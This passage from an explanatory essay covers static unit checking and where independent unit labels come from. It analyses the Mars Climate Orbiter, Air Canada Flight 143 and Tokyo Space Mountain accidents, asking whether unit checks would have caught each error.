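In every row, the program's arithmetic was compatible with the error. The check became useful when a person, or something else outside the faulty line, ruled out the label in the last column.

If a language model wrote the programs, some of these sources would no longer be independent, because the model would choose the variable names, write the comments and perhaps write the documentation. It could not change the length of a mile. It also could not change the ROS and MAVLink definitions or the simulator's records, as long as the developer prevented it from editing those files.

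These independent labels cover only part of a program. Kate and colleagues found that Phriky could assign units to less than a third of the variables that hold physical quantities but don't belong to a standard message. A model could give many of the others any label, as long as it was consistent with the fixed labels wherever the code connects them.

The field tests also can't show how often faulty code passes, because nobody knows how many errors the programs contain. They measure only false alarms, so they don't give the likelihood ratio of a pass. SA4U detected five of six bugs, which is the closest result to a detection rate, but Taylor and colleagues used those six because they could still build the software versions that contained them.

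The drone results suggest that outside labels are most valuable for messages between programs. Twelve of the 14 new bugs involved MAVLink messages, where one program has to interpret numbers that another program sent. That is partly because SA4U has the most information about those messages. But programmers are also least likely to notice mistakes there, because each program can be consistent on its own while the two disagree about the units.

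## Engineering accidents caused by unit errors

On 23 September 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft because one program wrote a file in one unit and another read it in a different unit. Each program could have been consistent on its own, like the drone software that misread messages from other programs. Accident inquiries often record details that bug reports leave out: the number passed on, its unit, the unit the receiver assumed, and the document that gave the correct unit. With these details, we can ask whether a unit check would have caught the error, first using labels from the people who made the error and then using labels from another source.

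The answers rest on reasoning, because nobody ran a unit checker on any of these cases. Accidents are also a biased sample, since each involved a mistake that got past every check in place at the time, while a mistake that a colleague or a program catches early rarely leads to an inquiry. These cases therefore can't show how often checks succeed.

| Accident | Number passed on | Actual unit | Unit assumed | Document with the right information |
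|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | impulse of thruster firings | pound-force seconds | newton seconds | interface specification for the file |
| Air Canada Flight 143, 1983 | fuel conversion factor, 1.77 | pounds per litre | kilograms per litre | flight operations manual |
| Space Mountain, Tokyo Disneyland, 2003 | axle diameter, 44.14 | millimetres | millimetres | revised design specification, which gave 45.00 |

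In the third case everyone had the right unit, but the number was out of date after a change from inches to metric.

### Two programs and one file

The Mars Climate Orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array made the wheels build up momentum, which the spacecraft regularly removed by firing small thrusters. Each firing also changed its course slightly. A ground program called Small Forces calculated the impulse of each firing, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote it to a file. Navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used the file to work out where the spacecraft was.

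The specification for the file required newton seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every thruster firing by that factor.

Suppose a thruster firing delivers 1 pound-force second, or 4.45 newton seconds. At the orbiter's launch mass of 629 kilograms, this changes its velocity by 4.45 / 629 metres per second, or about 7.1 millimetres per second. The navigation software treats the 1 as newton seconds and calculates 1.6 millimetres per second. The firings happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, and the small errors added up over the nine-month journey. The navigators aimed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at the closest point, but NASA later calculated that the spacecraft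 had come within about 57 kilometres, and it could not survive below 80 kilometres.

Two simplified lines show why each program could be consistent on its own. The first represents the ground program and the second represents the navigation software.

```
impulse = impulse_per_pulse * pulses
velocity_change = impulse / mass
```

If `impulse_per_pulse` is in pound-force seconds and `pulses` is a plain number, the first line gives pound-force seconds and passes. If `impulse` is in newton seconds and `mass` is in kilograms, the second line gives metres per second and also passes. The file between the two programs holds numbers without units. It would do so even if both programs were written in F#, because F# drops units before a program runs.

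A checker can detect the conflict only if it compares the label on the number written to the file with the label on the number read from it. It must also track units as well as dimensions, because both numbers are impulses and so have the same dimensions.

#### Which labels the specification could protect

The interface specification was an independent annotation. If a checker had used it to set the label on the program's output, the result of the check would still have depended on who labelled the thruster data.

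| Label on the thruster data | Label on the output | Check of the ground program |
|---|---|---|
| pound-force seconds | pound-force seconds, chosen by the programmer | pass |
| pound-force seconds | newton seconds, fixed by the specification | fail |
| newton seconds, chosen by the programmer | newton seconds, fixed by the specification | pass |

A programmer who knew the data was in pound-force seconds but had overlooked the specification would have written the labels in the first row, and fixing the output would have exposed the error. If the programmer had believed the data was already metric, they would have written the labels in the last row. The specification alone would not have exposed the error in that case, because the free label on the input would have hidden it, as in the energy program.

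The thruster manufacturer supplied the performance figures, so a data sheet stating their unit could have provided a second outside label, this one for the input. With the input and output labels both fixed, the program could have passed the check only if someone had converted the data.

A unit field in the file would have been weaker protection. If the ground program had copied "newton seconds" from the specification into that field and then written the numbers in pound-force seconds, the label would have passed a check by the navigation software even though the numbers were in the wrong unit.

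NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for the agency's staff, reports that neither the programmers nor the testers used the specification properly. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had tested the Small Forces software from end to end. Such a test could have revealed the error without any labels, by comparing the navigation software's result with a known change in velocity.

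#### Measurements that could have exposed the error

The spacecraft had its own, correct version of the calculation, which used metric units. It routinely sent the velocity changes it calculated to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. The board concluded that comparing these figures with tracking data early on might have revealed the problem. The two versions did not share the mistake, unlike the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment that failed on the same inputs.

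The tracking data was also independent of the ground program, but it was poorly suited to finding this error. Navigators measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth. The thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that direction, so most of the missing velocity change had no direct effect on the measurement.

The board called the wrong units the root cause and named eight contributing causes:

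- the team did not detect that its model of the velocity changes was wrong
- the navigators were unfamiliar with the spacecraft
- the team did not carry out a fifth course correction, which could have raised the orbit
- systems engineers did not manage the move from development to operations adequately
- the parts of the project communicated poorly
- the navigation team was too small
- staff had too little training
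- the project did not test and verify the ground software adequately.

Carl Pilcher, NASA's science director for solar system exploration, similarly said that "our systems designed to recognize and correct human error failed us" (*Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, Los Angeles Times).

### A fuel factor with no unit

In 1983, Air Canada was introducing the Boeing 767, whose fuel gauges read in kilograms, into a fleet that otherwise used pounds. On 23 July, the gauges on one of the new aircraft were blank before it left Montreal for Edmonton via Ottawa. Technicians measured the depth of the fuel with sticks built into the tanks and used a chart to convert the depth to litres. They and the pilots then had to convert the litres to kilograms.

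The fueller of Air Canada Flight 143 gave 1.77 as the fuel's "specific gravity", but the number was the weight of a litre of fuel in pounds. *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) reconstructs the calculation.

| Step | What they did | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| fuel already on board | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| converted to kilograms | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597 | 7,682 × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 |
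| still needed to reach 22,300 | 8,703 | 16,120 |
| converted to litres | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 = 4,916 | 16,120 × 2.2 ÷ 1.77 = 20,036 |

The fueller rounded the order to 5,000 litres, a quarter of what the aircraft needed. The aircraft left with about 10,200 kilograms of fuel instead of at least 22,300. Both engines stopped on the way from Ottawa to Edmonton. The captain, who was also a glider pilot, landed without power at a disused air base in Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone got out safely.

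The result of a unit check on this calculation depends on the units someone assigns to 1.77. The fuel on board must be in kilograms, because the next step subtracts it from a requirement in kilograms.

| Label on 1.77 | Unit of 7,682 × 1.77 | Subtraction from 22,300 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| kilograms per litre, as the crew believed | kilograms | pass |
| pounds per litre, the true unit | pounds | fail |
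| no unit, as the name "specific gravity" implies | litres | fail |

If the crew had written the unit labels, the check would have passed, because litres times kilograms per litre does give kilograms. A checker that tracks units would have reported the error if the conversion factor had been labelled correctly.

The check in the last row would have failed for the correct value, about 0.8, as well as for 1.77, because specific gravity has no unit. For a liquid, it is the density of the liquid divided by the density of water. The obvious way to clear the error is to relabel the factor as kilograms per litre. This is right for 0.8, because a litre of water weighs about a kilogram, but it would also let the wrong value of 1.77 pass the check.

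#### Checking the arithmetic again

Captain Pearson checked the figures and told the technicians they looked "mathematically correct". Lockwood's reconstruction also shows correct arithmetic, with the only error in the meaning given to 1.77. Pearson's approval, like a unit checker's certificate, applied to the steps of the calculation but not to the factor 1.77 itself.

Pearson also asked for a second fuel check in Ottawa. Technicians there measured 11,430 litres, a fueller supplied a factor of 1.78, and Pearson calculated a little over 20,000. The result was close to what the crew expected after the flight from Montreal, so they accepted it. The fuel actually weighed about 9,250 kilograms.

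The technicians measured the depth again for the second check, so it could have revealed a leak or a misread measuring stick. It couldn't reveal the wrong conversion factor, because the crew received nearly the same number under the same name and interpreted it the same way. The checks were therefore about equally likely to agree whether the factor was right or wrong.

#### A known density and a doubtful manual

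Comparing the factor with the known density of jet fuel exposes the mistake. A litre of jet fuel weighs about 0.8 kilograms, and fuel at 1.77 kilograms per litre would be much denser than water. This comparison tests the value, not the unit, since both numbers can be labelled "kilograms per litre". A program could run the same test by rejecting any fuel density outside a plausible range.

The airline's flight operations manual gave a specific gravity of 0.80 for the fuel and a formula for converting litres to pounds and then dividing by 2.2 to get kilograms. That morning in Edmonton, the aircraft's previous captain and a fueller had each converted between litres and kilograms correctly. The captain knew from experience that the factor was around 0.8.

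However, some outside sources would have been unreliable. The superintendent of one fuelling operation testified that Air Canada's fuelling manual gave the specific gravity as 0.8 in some places and 8.0 in others. The second figure fits the weight in pounds of an imperial gallon of fuel. A manager at another fuelling company testified that specific gravity did not exist in the metric system, and a fueller in Ottawa did not know that the 767 measured fuel in kilograms. A checker that took its labels from these people or that manual might have received false ones. Air Canada later removed the term "specific gravity" from its fuel form.

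Lockwood rejected the idea that a "metric mix-up" explained the accident. A technician in Montreal had switched a faulty part of the fuel gauge system back on to test it, which blanked the gauges, and then forgot to switch it off. The airline had no working spare. Neither the pilots nor the technicians had training in the conversion, and the airline had not clearly assigned the task to anyone. Its rules also prohibited departure with all the gauges blank. Working gauges would have shown the weight of the fuel without a conversion factor.

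### An axle with the right unit and the wrong size

On 5 December 2003, an axle broke on the Space Mountain roller coaster at Tokyo Disneyland and a vehicle derailed. The Japan Times' *Disneyland execs punished over mishap* (2004) reports that nobody was injured and that the park's operator disciplined 17 officials.

*Cause of the Space Mountain Incident Determined*, by the ride's operator, Oriental Land Co., traces an axle failure to an outdated drawing. In September 1995, the company changed the specification for the axle bearings from inches to metric sizes and increased the axle diameter from 44.14 to 45.00 millimetres to match, but it did not withdraw the old drawing. In August 2002, staff used that drawing to order 30 axles. The gap between axle and bearing should have been about 0.2 millimetres, but with the thinner axle it was about 1.06. The extra play increased the vibration until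 the axle failed from fatigue.

A unit check would have passed no matter who wrote the labels, because the diameters on the old drawing and of the bearing were both in millimetres, and the supplier read the drawing that way. Subtracting the axle's diameter from the bearing's gives a gap in millimetres, whether the gap is 0.2 or 1.06. The change of units led to the accident by leaving a wrong number with the right unit.

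A different consistency check could have caught the error. A program that checked the sizes of both parts against the required gap would have rejected the old axle with the new bearing, provided it took the bearing's size from the current specification. If it had taken both sizes from the drawings made before 1995, it would presumably have found a good fit, because those parts were designed to go together.

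Measuring the axles has a similar weakness. The supplier may have delivered exactly what the drawing specified. If so, an inspector who measured 44.14 millimetres and compared it with the order would have approved the axles. To catch the error, the inspector would have needed the new drawing or the bearing. Oriental Land addressed both parts of the problem by having a single group manage the drawings and inspect deliveries, and by having staff use special gauges to measure the axles and the holes they fit into.

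This case is less certain than the other two because the account comes from the company responsible for the ride. The company says all the other axles it ordered after the 1995 change were the right size. The old drawing therefore did no harm for almost seven years, and nobody could have told from the correct orders that it was still available.

### Whether people would have acted on an alarm

A unit checker prevents an accident only if someone responds to its report. In the two larger accidents, people had warnings and carried on.

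The orbiter's navigators could not use the Small Forces files for the first four months of the flight because of formatting errors. They began using them in April 1999, and within a week there were signs that the files understated the effect of the thrusters. The navigators discussed the discrepancies by email instead of filing a formal report, and nobody resolved them. In the last week, their estimate of the closest approach fell from 226 kilometres to between 150 and 170, and an hour before arrival it fell to as low as 110. The team discussed the fifth course correction but had not prepared for it.

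They might have treated a warning from a unit checker the same way. But a discrepancy in a trajectory can have many causes, while a checker can identify the line of code and the two units that conflict. It can also do this before launch, when the error is easy to fix.

On Flight 143, one of the Montreal technicians suspected that the result had to be divided by about two to convert it to kilograms. The technician didn't know the exact figure, ran out of paper and left the calculation to the others. Pearson read the rule against flying with blank gauges but believed that the maintenance department could grant an exception and had done so. The belief had some basis, since an Air Canada director told the inquiry that staff obtained improper exemptions from the equipment rules about twice a month.
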